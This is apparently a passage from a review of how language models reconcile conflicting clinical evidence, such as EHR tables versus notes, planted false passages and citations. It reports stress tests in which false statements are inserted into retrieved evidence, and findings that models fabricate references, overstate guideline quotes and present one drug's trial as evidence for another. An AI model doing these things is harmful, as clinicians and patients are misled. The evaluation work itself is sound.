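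Medication lists go out of date partly because stopping a drug and closing its order can be separate steps. In *Medication information completeness in discharge summaries from a Norwegian rural hospital*, only 38% of 240 discharge summaries had a medication list marked as reconciled, meaning someone had checked it against the patient's other medication information. *Medication Discrepancies and Regimen Complexity in Decompensated Cirrhosis* compared the electronic record with what patients said they took. The two differed on 730 of 919 medications, and 298 of these were drugs missing from the record.

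*Using Electronic Patient Records to Discover Disease Correlations and Stratify Patient Cohorts* explains that Danish hospitals also report diagnosis codes for reimbursement, and that the amount depends on the code, which biases the coding to an unknown degree. The codes typically cover only the current hospital stay, so an older condition may appear only in the notes.

Clinicians record some facts only in free text because no code fits them or because finding one takes too long, according to *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records*. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* also lists clinical uncertainty, stigma and poor training in coding as reasons. A new diagnosis may also reach a family doctor in a hospital letter that nobody codes.

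*Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* (Seinen, Kors and colleagues, 2025) compared coded entries with notes in the records of 1.8 million Dutch primary care patients. Only 13% of the clinical concepts that software found in the notes had a similar coded entry, while 42% of coded entries had a counterpart in the notes. The other 87% of concepts in the notes are not all gaps in the coded data, because notes mention many things that nobody would bother to code. But a system that searches only the coded data will miss a lot of the information in the notes.

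### How often do they disagree?

The measured rate of agreement between notes and tables depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 27,552 medication mentions in one US center's clinic notes with the patients' coded medication history. It found a record of the same drug at the same visit for 16.7% of mentions. The figure rose to 90.2% when a match could also be a record of the same ingredient or broad drug category, at the same visit or within 30 days of the note.

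Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the records conflict. The strict rule counts a difference of a few days as a mismatch, while the loose one can match two different drugs. The list of mentions is also unreliable. A language model proposed the mentions, and an audit classed only 582 of 1,000 sampled mentions as valid medications with acceptable boundaries.

In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 8,042 items in 105 notes against the coded tables for the same intensive-care patients and found 2,195 (27%) inconsistent. The rate was 42% in discharge summaries, 16% in physicians' notes and 17% in nursing notes.

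About half of these inconsistencies were statements with no supporting entry in the tables. In the other half, about 14% of all items, an entry existed but differed from the note. Half of the differing fields concerned time, and 31% concerned a value such as a dose or laboratory result.

Many of the timing differences are probably harmless. The 2024 study found a similar overall rate, 28%, and about a third of its inconsistencies were one-hour time differences, which may come from the record software. The two studies appear to use the same 105 notes, so the similar rates are not independent confirmation. The notes all come from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

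### Is the patient taking an anticoagulant?

Suppose a man in hospital has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The medication table lists apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that reduces clotting), as active since March 3. A note from March 10 reads "GI bleed overnight, Eliquis held". On March 14, a doctor planning a lumbar puncture asks whether the patient is taking an anticoagulant. A wrong "no" could lead to bleeding around the spine, and a wrong "yes" could delay a test he needs.

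The system first has to match the drug names. Eliquis is a brand name for apixaban, so a search for "apixaban" will miss the note. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, comparing the text directly gave the correct standard name for 81% of drug mentions, and tidying the text and adding a list of alternative names raised this to 94%. The doctor also asked about anticoagulants in general, so if the man is receiving heparin injections, the answer is yes even though his apixaban is on hold.

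Next, the system has to sort the events by when they happened rather than when someone wrote them down. The doctor paused apixaban after ordering it, so the order does not contradict the note. But the note does not show that the drug is still on hold four days later, so the system has to look for evidence of a restart, such as a new order, a later note or a recorded dose.

The system also has to consider what each source can establish. As with metformin, an active order does not prove that the patient is taking the drug, and the note shows only that a clinician decided to pause it on March 10. In hospital, the nurses' administration record is better evidence of what he has received. If it is complete and shows no apixaban since March 9 and no other anticoagulant, the system can answer that he is not receiving one. It should also say when he last received apixaban, because the drug takes time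 to wear off, and warn that the order is still active.

If the patient were at home, there would be no such record, and a pharmacy refill would show only that he collected the tablets. The system should then report that the order is active, that a March 10 note records a pause, and that it found no record of a restart, so the doctor can ask the patient.

Two simple rules would avoid all this work, but both can fail:

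| What happened after the March 10 note | Taking apixaban on March 14? | "Trust the table" | "Trust the newest entry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody restarted the drug or closed the order | No | Wrong | Right |
| A doctor restarted it on March 12, but a March 14 note repeats the pasted line "Eliquis held" | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| It stayed on hold, but on March 13 someone imported an old list that shows it as active | No | Wrong | Wrong |

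In the last case, the newest entry is in the table but contains the oldest information. Always preferring the notes would give the right answer there but fail in the second case.

### Testing whether models find the disagreements

The 2024 dataset, EHRCon, covered numbers and simple events, such as a white blood cell count of 10.0 or the start of an antibiotic. Kwon and colleagues labeled each item "consistent" or "inconsistent" rather than true or false, because either the note or the table could be wrong. Their system, CheckEHR, used a language model in eight steps to turn a note into database queries. It found and correctly labeled up to 61% of the items.

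The 2026 benchmark, EHR-ReasonCon, adds statements that require interpretation. To check "anemia on admission", a model has to find the hemoglobin results from around that day and judge whether they are low. To check that a fever began on day 6, it has to look at the temperatures from the preceding days as well.

Eight trained annotators labeled the items, two to each note, and physicians settled the remaining disputes. The two annotators gave the same label to 88.8% of the items that both had identified. Since 73% of all items are consistent, annotators who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree about 60% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement is roughly 0.72, where 1 is perfect. This is good but leaves some doubt about individual labels.

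Kwon and colleagues also built EHR-Inspector, which follows the annotators' procedure. It splits the note into topics, converts phrases such as "postoperative day 3" into dates, and picks out items that the tables could confirm. It drops past history and future plans, then lets the model search the tables before labeling each item. The results below use the more lenient of two grading rules. Recall is the share of the annotators' items that the system both found and labeled correctly:

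| Model | Recall, discharge summaries | Recall, physicians' notes | Recall, nursing notes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 80% | 73% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56% | 55% | 60% | 63–65% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49% | 29% | 50% | 33–47% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30% | 28% | 28% | 55–61% |

With Gemini, the older system, CheckEHR, had a recall of only 28% to 49%, so the new method is a large improvement. With GPT-OSS, the difference between the two systems could be due to chance.

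These scores combine consistent and inconsistent items, so they don't show how many disagreements a system catches. A system that found every item and labeled them all consistent would have a recall of about 73% without detecting any disagreements. On physicians' notes, its recall would be 84%, above Gemini's 80%. No real system finds every item, but the example shows why a hospital would need separate results for the inconsistent ones.

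The lenient rule also accepts some answers that contradict the annotators. For example, if a note mentions the right wrist and the table mentions the right arm, the LLM judge can accept either label as long as the reasoning is sensible. Under the stricter rule, Gemini's recall was 65% to 73%.

The researchers reviewed 100 errors from each model. The most common error was stopping the search before finding enough evidence, so these were mostly retrieval errors. Models also searched for "HR" after finding that the table used "Heart Rate", confused the order of events, or applied incorrect medical knowledge. GPT-OSS made relatively few timing errors, mainly because it often stopped before reaching the step where they occur.

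Some of Gemini's success may come from descriptions of this public database in its training data. When the researchers renamed the database's tables and columns, the F₁ score fell from 74.4 to 69.7. All four models are also much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

The task also requires only a label. For the man on apixaban, "inconsistent" would be correct, but it would not answer the doctor's question. Teams that use models to extract research data from notes have run into the same difficulty. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) lists conflicting extractions among the barriers its projects had not resolved.

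### When a medical database conflicts with the literature

Structured and written sources of medical knowledge can also conflict. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between items, such as a disease and its treatment. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) built graphs for six rare neuromuscular diseases in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, combining facts from expert references with facts that language models extracted from PubMed abstracts.

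If an abstract contradicts a fact from the expert references, the graph keeps the reference's version, which is another form of "trust the table". This protects against a single bad paper, but it could also preserve outdated advice after better evidence appears. One author alone initially selected the protected facts. These facts are also a small part of what the model receives, since 89% of the links retrieved in the tests came from one paper and one extraction model.

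When GPT-4.1 answered questions about 36 invented cases, it covered 74% of the expected clinical points from memory, 69% with text passages and 72% with the graph. These differences could be due to chance. With the graph, 37% of the claims had a PubMed identifier that a reader could check, while the other answers had none.

To summarize this, Ahmed and colleagues created a score in which lower is better:

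provenance gap = coverage − (traceability × reliability)

Coverage is the share of expected clinical points in the answer, and traceability is the share of claims with a checkable identifier. Reliability is a fixed weight for each method. The final score is the average of the case scores, with negative ones set to zero. The graph scored 0.366, text passages 0.688 and memory alone 0.743.

An answer can score better under this formula by leaving things out. One that covered only 30% of the expected points and cited nothing would score 0.30, better than the graph's average, and a blank answer would score zero, the best possible score. The weights are also hard to justify. Citations from the graph count at 0.97 and those from memory at 0.80, but those from text passages count at only 0.50. These weights made no difference here because the memory and text-passage groups had no identifiers, but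 they would penalize a text system that cited every claim correctly.

The comparison was also unfair to text retrieval because the researchers removed the citation details from the passages, so the model had no identifiers to copy, while the graph supplied one with each fact. They conclude that traceability requires graph structure, but a text system with an identifier on every passage might have done just as well.

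The graph's advantage over no retrieval is better supported. Three neurologists who did not know which system produced each answer rated the graph's answers 0.67 to 1.65 points higher for verifiability, on a five-point scale, than answers produced without retrieval. They did not rate the text-passage answers.

The researchers also inserted 15 false statements into the graph's evidence, such as a wrong first-line treatment. The model still answered correctly in 12 cases, mixed correct and incorrect information in one, and followed the false statement in two. In one, it repeated that corticosteroids are contraindicated in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where they are standard treatment. In the other, it recommended corticosteroids as the first treatment for Guillain-Barré syndrome and said that intravenous immunoglobulin, which is effective, does not work.

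With only 15 cases, the true resistance rate could be from about 55% to 93%. Resistance is desirable only when the evidence is wrong. A model that relies on its training to reject a false statement may reject a correct new guideline for the same reason, and the experiment had no matching cases with new, correct evidence. The researchers call all 15 errors detectable because each had a citation trail, but they did not test whether clinicians would follow the trail and notice the error.

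### Ways to combine the sources

The simplest design converts the tables to text and places them in the same prompt as the notes. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) does this with laboratory results, medications and discharge notes. Yang and colleagues found that presenting patient tables in natural language helped models with calculations, but no format consistently helped with tasks that required medical knowledge.

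In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) tested four formats for the medication orders of 200 synthetic patients. Mistral-7B, a small model, had an F₁ score of 0.72 when listing active drugs from raw FHIR data and 0.91 when listing them from plain sentences. But the sentence version put the active drugs first under their own heading, so the conversion program had already identified them for the model.

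For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, Pator recommends raw data, which scored 0.996 compared with 0.985 for sentences. Sentences scored lower because the scoring program could not read three of the outputs. The other 197 were perfect, compared with 196 for raw data. A chronological list was clearly worse, at 0.874.

The answer key treats every order marked "active" as a current medication. That is reasonable for comparing formats, but a model with a perfect score would list apixaban for the man whose doctor had paused it. Software can also hide the problem by converting an active order into the sentence "The patient takes apixaban".

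A system can instead query each source separately and compare the results, as EHR-Inspector does. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a similar design that compares a patient's own statements with the FHIR record and labels each one as an agreement, a contradiction or a gap in the record. The model gives less weight to old medication lists but not to old allergy entries. This is more sensible than always favoring the newest entry, though allergy lists can be wrong too. Querying sources separately keeps track of where each fact came from, but it fails if the system misses a brand name or stops searching too early.

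Merging tables and notes into a graph makes it easier to connect a bleed, a paused drug and a later restart. The graph should keep evidence for and against a claim separate. *Search Broadly, Seek Evidence on Both Sides, Decide Narrowly* (2026) scored the two independently, and its system never reported support for an event when the researchers had hidden the evidence. Two versions that combined the scores reported support in 96.6% and 93.1% of those cases. Even with separate scores, the system verified 77.9% of the chains of events it reconstructed but could tie only 57.9% to source evidence.

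Building a graph from prose also introduces errors. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026), language models converted guideline text into 565 formal rules, and an expert found that only about 80% matched the original exactly. If a graph contains only the converted rules, a clinician cannot see where the conversion went wrong.

The remaining option is to show the conflict to the clinician. *ARCagent* (2026) does this for guidelines on chronic fatigue syndrome. When asked whether doctors still recommend graded exercise therapy, it retrieves passages from the British and German health institutes and explains that the British guideline advises against the therapy. For the man on apixaban, a similar display could show the active order beside the note from March 10.

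A doctor can check one important conflict, but the discharge summaries in EHR-ReasonCon contain an average of 38 inconsistencies each. Few doctors would have time to check them all, so the system would need to rank an inconsistency about a paused anticoagulant well above one about a blood test recorded an hour late.

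## Why do models fail with the evidence in front of them?

Showing a doctor the right order beside the right note helps only if the model has interpreted both correctly, and in many tests the model had the evidence it needed and still answered incorrectly. Irrelevant passages and the double counting of trials explain some of these errors. Researchers have also blamed long inputs, conflicts between the evidence and what the model learned in training, a failure to apply known rules, and biases like those of doctors. Controlled experiments show that length and conflict can cause errors. The evidence that unapplied rules and biases cause them is weaker, largely because of how the studies scored the answers.

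### Long inputs

A hospital record can run to millions of tokens, so it matters whether length itself reduces accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this with sums, school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and programming, which most models do well when the input is short. They put all the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with unrelated essays in between. Accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the inputs grew.

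In a separate run, the models had to repeat the evidence and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, about as many as with short inputs, yet its accuracy on the questions fell by 24.2%. The model could clearly find the evidence when asked to repeat it, but it is less certain that it did so while answering the questions.

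The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still fell by at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens. When they moved the blank space to the front, so that the evidence came directly before the question, accuracy fell by up to 20%. In another version, they moved the evidence back to the start and masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it. Accuracy fell by 7.9 to 50 percentage points.

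Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance. Their controls make distraction an unlikely explanation, but neither of the last two isolates length completely. The model still processes blank space, and masked filler still separates the evidence from the question. They ran these two controls and the recitation check only on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both small open-weight models.

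Larger models' scores fell less. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task and none on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 improved at school mathematics. Claude's exam score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its responses probably contained no valid choice. Claude's published scores for sums are identical to its scores for programming at every length, which looks like a copying mistake.

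The proposed remedy has the model recite the relevant evidence, then answer from a new prompt that contains only the question and the recited text. At 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral's score in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The score also rose without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so length does not explain all of the gain. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a standard test with long documents.

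Recitation is risky in medicine because anything the model leaves out of its first answer is also missing from the second prompt. If the recited text omits the note that the metformin patient stopped taking the drug, the model can no longer correct itself.

None of these tasks was clinical. *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025) found no relation between the file size of a cancer note and GPT-4's error rate (p = 0.736), but it used 40 single notes, which are far shorter than a whole record. In *VELD-QA*, irrelevant pages did little harm to the strongest models of late 2026, though three pages is also a short input. Length probably harms these models less than it harms Llama and Mistral, but neither result shows how they perform on a full chart.

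### When the evidence contradicts training

A model that has learned one thing and reads another can make two opposite mistakes. It can reject correct evidence or accept false evidence.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models accept false evidence. They took 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers, and the trial reports behind them, and replaced the treatment throughout with an invented word, a different medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas.

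Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as if the altered treatments were real. They chose "uncertain" more often without the trial reports, so they could sometimes detect a problem. When a prompt told them to be skeptical, their average rate of "uncertain" answers was still less than 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones. A prompt that cast the model as an experienced clinician made no difference. One model suggested that "SIM card" as a treatment might mean a flat, absorbable material. When the treatment was toxic, up to 80% of the written reasoning showed no sign that the model had detected a problem.

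The results are less alarming than they sound. The questions asked what the outcome was "given these studies", so a correct summary of an absurd trial would give an absurd answer. For 46% of the questions, the expected answer was "no difference", so a model that accepted the evidence on those questions was not recommending the poison. The models' real fault was omitting a warning that a doctor would surely have given. They also omitted it when they could answer in their own words.

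A hospital's document collection is more likely to contain a plausible error than a trial of mustard gas. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, changed a single statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer. They then counted how often a model that had answered correctly from memory switched to that wrong answer. One prompt told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The other let it prefer its own knowledge when the documents contradicted well-known facts. These are the results for five of the 15 systems on 1,000 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam:

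| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with accurate evidence: trust documents / trust own knowledge | Misled by false evidence: trust documents / trust own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 91.2% | 96.8% / 95.8% | 21.4% / 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | 96.2% / 88.7% | 18.7% / 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.9% | 86.3% / 84.2% | 23.6% / 10.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3% | 76.6% / 78.9% | 41.7% / 24.3% |
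| Search-R1 | 59.7% | 83.3% / 85.7% | 52.6% / 43.8% |

The last column covers only the questions that each model had answered correctly from memory. As expected, every system was misled more often when told to trust the documents. Even when the prompt allowed it to disagree with them, GPT-5.6 gave up a correct answer about one time in ten. Human annotators found faults in 12% of a sample of the altered English passages, but excluding those passages barely changed the gap between the two prompts.

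GPT-5.6 also avoided the false answer almost 80% of the time when told to follow the documents, which seems to conflict with the near-total acceptance that Mo and colleagues report. The study designs probably explain much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues altered only one statement, so the other passages could still support the right answer. Mo's team replaced every mention of the treatment, for example with ladders, and the models had no prior knowledge of what such a trial should find.

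Search-R1, which was trained to use search results, was misled in 43.8% of cases even when it could prefer its own knowledge. That training may have made it rely too heavily on search results, but Search-R1 also differs from the other systems in other ways.

A model could also make the opposite mistake and reject correct evidence. The middle column shows that Claude's accuracy with accurate evidence fell from 96.2% to 88.7%, slightly below its score from memory, when the prompt let it prefer its own knowledge. Rejecting correct passages could explain this drop, although the same change of prompt slightly helped Llama and Search-R1. DeepSeek did worse with accurate evidence than from memory under both prompts, which is harder to explain.

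### Why neither source can always win

Suppose the context supports the right answer to a share *e* of the questions, and the model would answer a share *m* correctly from memory. A model that always follows the context has an accuracy of *e*, and one that always trusts its training has an accuracy of *m*. A model that could always tell which source to believe would be right whenever either source was. If the two sources fail independently, its accuracy would be:

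1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *m*)

With *e* and *m* both at 0.90, each fixed rule gives 0.90 and perfect judgment gives 0.99.

The values also change from question to question. A model that always follows the context will answer incorrectly when given an outdated passage on metformin. A model that always answers from its training will also be wrong if it learned the old cut-off, even when given the new label. For questions about a patient's own record, *m* is close to zero.

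The results from Zhou and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when each prompt is better. Telling GPT-5.6 to trust the documents gains 1.0 point when the evidence is accurate. When the evidence is false, it costs 11.6 points on the 91.2% of questions that the model knew, or 10.6 points overall. The instruction therefore pays off only if fewer than about 9% of the passages are false:

1.0 / (1.0 + 10.6) ≈ 0.09

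For Claude, the same instruction adds 7.5 points when the passages are true and subtracts 9.5 when they are false, so it helps until about 44% of the passages are false. This calculation counts only switches to the planted answer and leaves out questions that the model could not answer from memory. It also uses exam questions, most of which the leading models can already answer. For a guideline published last month, trusting the documents would be better even if many more of the passages were false.

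### Knowing a rule without applying it

Models sometimes draw the wrong conclusion even when the evidence agrees with their training. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) gave six models short clinical texts, each paired with a statement, and asked whether the text implied the statement, contradicted it or left it open ("neutral").

In the causal attribution task, the text gave a result without a comparison group. In one example, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, and the statement was that the drug speeds up healing. A separate true-or-false question tested whether the model knew the rule that, without a comparison group, the result proves nothing about the drug.

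Every model except the small Llama 3.2 scored at least 0.95 on these checks. On the task itself, the average was 0.49 according to the paper, although the scores in its results table average 0.46. Scores ranged from 0.07 for Llama 3.2 to 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given the same input for the wound example, one response pointed out that there was no control group, while another made a clear reasoning error by taking the 40% healing rate as support for the claim.

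However, the scores may be wrong, because the template for this task gives "contradiction" as the correct label. The paper defines a contradiction as a text and a statement that cannot both be true, but 8 healed wounds do not rule out that the drug helps. The correct label is "neutral", and the paper's discussion treats it as correct. If the scoring program followed the template, models lost points for right answers.

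Another task has a similar problem. In its example, a woman with an eGFR of 25 takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day, and the statement to be judged is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The answer key again gives "contradiction", because the drug is contraindicated. But metformin can still lower blood sugar when it is unsafe, so a model could answer "neutral" even if it had correctly identified the drug as unsafe for her.

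Models averaged 0.04 on this kind of question, and OpenAI's o3 scored zero. o3 also scored zero on a task about judging risk, where Llama 3.2, a much weaker model with 3 billion parameters, scored about 0.26. When a much weaker model scores that much higher, problems with the labels are a more likely explanation for the stronger model's low score than a lack of skill.

The checks were also easier than the tasks. A random guess is right half the time on a true-or-false check but a third of the time on a task with three labels. The check mentions the rule, which the model has to recall without help in the task. With only ten items per task, a few disputed labels can change the result.

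Jullien and colleagues call the gap a fundamental limitation that larger models and more data will not remove on their own. In their own results, though, asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step raised its causal attribution score from 0.22 to 0.64, which makes the claim doubtful because an architectural limit should not depend so heavily on the prompt.

Results from newer models are consistent with this. GPT-5.6 Luna did far better on patient records once the prompt included the rules for status fields, and GPT-5.5 stopped counting one trial twice when told that reports of the same trial are not independent. These tasks differed from the original one, so the results do not establish how the newer models would score on it. They do show that recent models can apply a rule reliably once it is stated, but have more difficulty applying it unprompted.

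### Errors that resemble doctors' biases

Doctors sometimes fix on an early clue and discount what comes later, which psychologists call anchoring. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes on Performance* illustrates how a model could do the same. In its example, a patient with epilepsy collapses and the heart tracing shows complete heart block, but the model chooses a seizure as the cause.

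Kenaston and colleagues, at the Mayo Clinic and other centers, looked for such patterns in GPT-4's reading of real cancer notes. They developed a list of error types from 600 responses to 40 notes on breast and pancreatic cancer, then applied it to 822 responses to 24 notes on prostate cancer. GPT-4 made an error in 23.1% of its interpretations. That figure includes every kind of error, and those that the researchers classed as reasoning errors occurred in 19.7%. Their main types were:

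| Error type | What the annotators looked for |
|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | The model did not check whether the information was appropriate for the answer |
| Anchoring bias | It put too much weight on one piece of information |
| Premature closure | It reached an appropriate answer without enough evidence |
| Stark omission | It ignored information that it needed |
| Factual error | It relied on a false fact |
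| Chart context error | The organization of the note led it to distort information |

The remaining errors were comprehension errors, such as misunderstanding the question or inventing information. In the breast and pancreatic notes, confirmation bias made up 25.2% of errors, factual errors 21.9% and chart context errors 20.2%. Every other type made up less than 10%.

The 23.1% measures faults in the model's written reasoning, not wrong answers. The annotators marked the first fault they found, and one type, premature closure, by definition ends in an appropriate answer. Some questions also asked for treatment recommendations based on US cancer guidelines, which the model had to know from training, so errors on those questions may reflect missing knowledge rather than misuse of the note.

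The breast and pancreatic questions are a better test because they mainly required the model to extract facts from the note. The paper reports an error rate of 27.4% for them, but its count of 129 erroneous responses out of 600 works out to 21.5%. Either rate is high for such a basic task, although GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models would probably do better.

Among 487 treatment recommendations, those with reasoning errors received lower ratings from blinded clinicians and departed from the guidelines more often. This is partly expected, since a wrong step tends to produce a wrong recommendation. The study did not measure how often oncologists make the same mistakes with the same notes.

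The names of the biases imply more than the annotators observed. Confirmation bias normally means favoring evidence that supports an existing belief. The annotators used the label when the model skipped a check, which can happen for many other reasons.

A better test of bias is to plant a misleading cue and see whether the answer changes. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, added such cues to 1,273 medical exam questions. GPT-4 was fairly resistant to them, even though annotators found "biases" in its reading of ordinary notes. Llama 2 70B was not resistant. More reasoning may not help models that are swayed by such cues. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* reached that conclusion for versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B.

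The cue can also come from the patient. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients held a wrong belief about their own diagnosis. This lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 39 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 46.7% and 81.0% of the errors matched the patient's belief, compared with the third expected if errors were random. The models are all old, but the comparison with unbiased consultations is much stronger evidence of bias than labelling a mistake as bias.

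A doctor's opinion may have a similar effect. One of the texts used by Jullien and colleagues describes a woman with fever, flank pain, painful urination and a urine culture positive for *E. coli*, whose doctor suspects a pulled muscle. One response included the point that the objective evidence indicated an infection, but its conclusion still matched the doctor's opinion.

Newer models still make errors that look like anchoring. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 assumed that a patient had HIV because the patient was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, which prevent infections. It then pursued Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer linked to HIV, throughout the first round. The patient was HIV-negative, had received the drugs after a transplant, and had relapsed lymphoma. The model drew a poor inference from the medication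 list, but it also needed to find out the patient's HIV status, so part of the failure may lie in its search for information.

### What happens inside the model?

Most of these studies observed only what the models wrote. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) notes that model errors can resemble human biases without sharing their psychological causes, and attributes the errors to statistical correlations in the training data and weak causal reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the resemblance is not evidence for it. Jullien and colleagues go further and conclude that models lack structured internal representations of clinical concepts, although they tested only the models' answers. The step-by-step reasoning that Kenaston and colleagues annotated is not a reliable record of how the models reached their answers either, because a model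 can write a justification that had no influence on its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* tests for this by altering the stated reasoning.

Experiments that intervene in the model's processing are more informative. Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which means that confusion from the filler cannot explain its errors. They suggest that the errors come from a bias toward certain text positions that models acquire in training. This explanation fits the result, but they did not retrain a model to see whether the problem disappeared.

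Mo and colleagues directly examined how Qwen2.5-7B represents the word "toaster" internally. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish real treatments from everyday objects using the numbers the model computes for each word. When altered trial reports described a toaster as the treatment, the classifier consistently placed it among the treatments after about six mentions. The shift was incomplete when the researchers scattered the word through random sentences from trials.

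They describe this as a rapid loss of the model's original knowledge, but reading a document does not change what a model has stored. If a trial report uses "toaster" as the name of a treatment, a competent reader will also understand the word that way. The experiment, which covers one word in one small model, shows that the representation changes with the context, but not that this change causes the uncritical answers. To test that, researchers would have to reverse the change inside the model and check whether its answers became more critical of the evidence.

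## Do citations and explanations show that the evidence was used?

A doctor cannot inspect a model's internal processing, so she has to judge an answer by its citations and explanation. A cited source may not exist, may not support the statement, or may not have influenced the answer. Citation correctness means that the source supports the statement, and faithfulness means that the answer depended on the source, although some papers use "faithfulness" for support alone.

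Suppose the model advises against starting metformin for the woman with an eGFR of 38 and cites the current FDA label. The label exists and supports the advice, but the model answered from its training and would have given the same advice whatever the label contained. If FDA later lowered the cut-off to 35, the model might still advise against starting the drug and cite the new label, which would contradict that advice.

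### Does the source exist?

Models that write references from memory often invent them. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of questions in neurocritical care, found that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated. Ahmed and colleagues reported that 88% of a model's author-and-year references pointed to the wrong paper.

Systems that search for their sources can do much better. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, while DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 citations only mentioned a guideline generally, which gives a doctor little to check. Models have also improved. *Trust, truth and transparency*, which examined surgical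 information, found invented references in 34% of cases for Grok 3 and none for Grok 4.

Software can look up a reference automatically, so this is the easiest of the three failures to eliminate.

### Does the source support the statement?

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to follow every clinical claim with a word-for-word quote. Claude Opus 5 gave an accurate quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. GPT-5-mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%.

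Most of the unsupported details were additions to what the quote said. In one answer, Opus wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks. The quote recommended telling her about aspirin but did not mention when to start. When an LLM judge searched the guideline sections that Opus had received, it found full support for 85.1% of the claims. Opus therefore seems to have left supporting text out of its quotes more often than it departed from the guidelines. More seriously, in 40 of its 645 quoted claims, Opus made a recommendation sound stronger than the quote did.

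Two of the researchers labeled 70 claims and agreed closely with the judge (κ = 0.86 and 0.81). Most models scored higher when asked for quotes that covered every point of a claim, so the original scores partly reflect how the models interpreted the instructions.

A sentence can mislead even when its source supports it. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) describes a search for whether antibiotics cause colon cancer. The answer began with "yes" and stated that antibiotics can slightly increase the risk. Studies have found an association between antibiotics and colon cancer, but the answer left out that there is no good evidence that antibiotics cause it.

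### When the evidence is about another drug

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studied a more dangerous mismatch, in which a model presents evidence about one drug as evidence about another. For example, a doctor might ask about a new migraine drug, and the search might return a trial of an older one. The model then answers that treatment halved the number of attacks and cites the trial.

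An ordinary support check compares each claim with the retrieved documents. The trial is real and does report that attacks fell by half, so the claim passes, even though the check does not establish whether the patients took the drug the doctor asked about. Strictly speaking, the citation is incorrect, because a trial of one drug does not support a claim about another. The check misses this because it separates the finding from the drug.

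The 13 models made this error in 8% to 87% of cases under the most adversarial conditions. Medical fine-tuning did not protect against it, with fine-tuned models reaching rates of up to 86.7%. In a deployed system, the rate was 7.8% across 740 drug–disease pairs and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. New drugs have fewer publications, so a search is probably more likely to return evidence about older, related drugs. The deployed rate is a better guide to ordinary use than the adversarial one, but it comes from a single system.

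When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents, the models stopped misattributing it but made up evidence instead.

Models can confuse drugs even when they are given no documents. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examined 70 answers that treated fictitious drugs as real. About 79% contained information traceable to real drugs, often ones with similar names.

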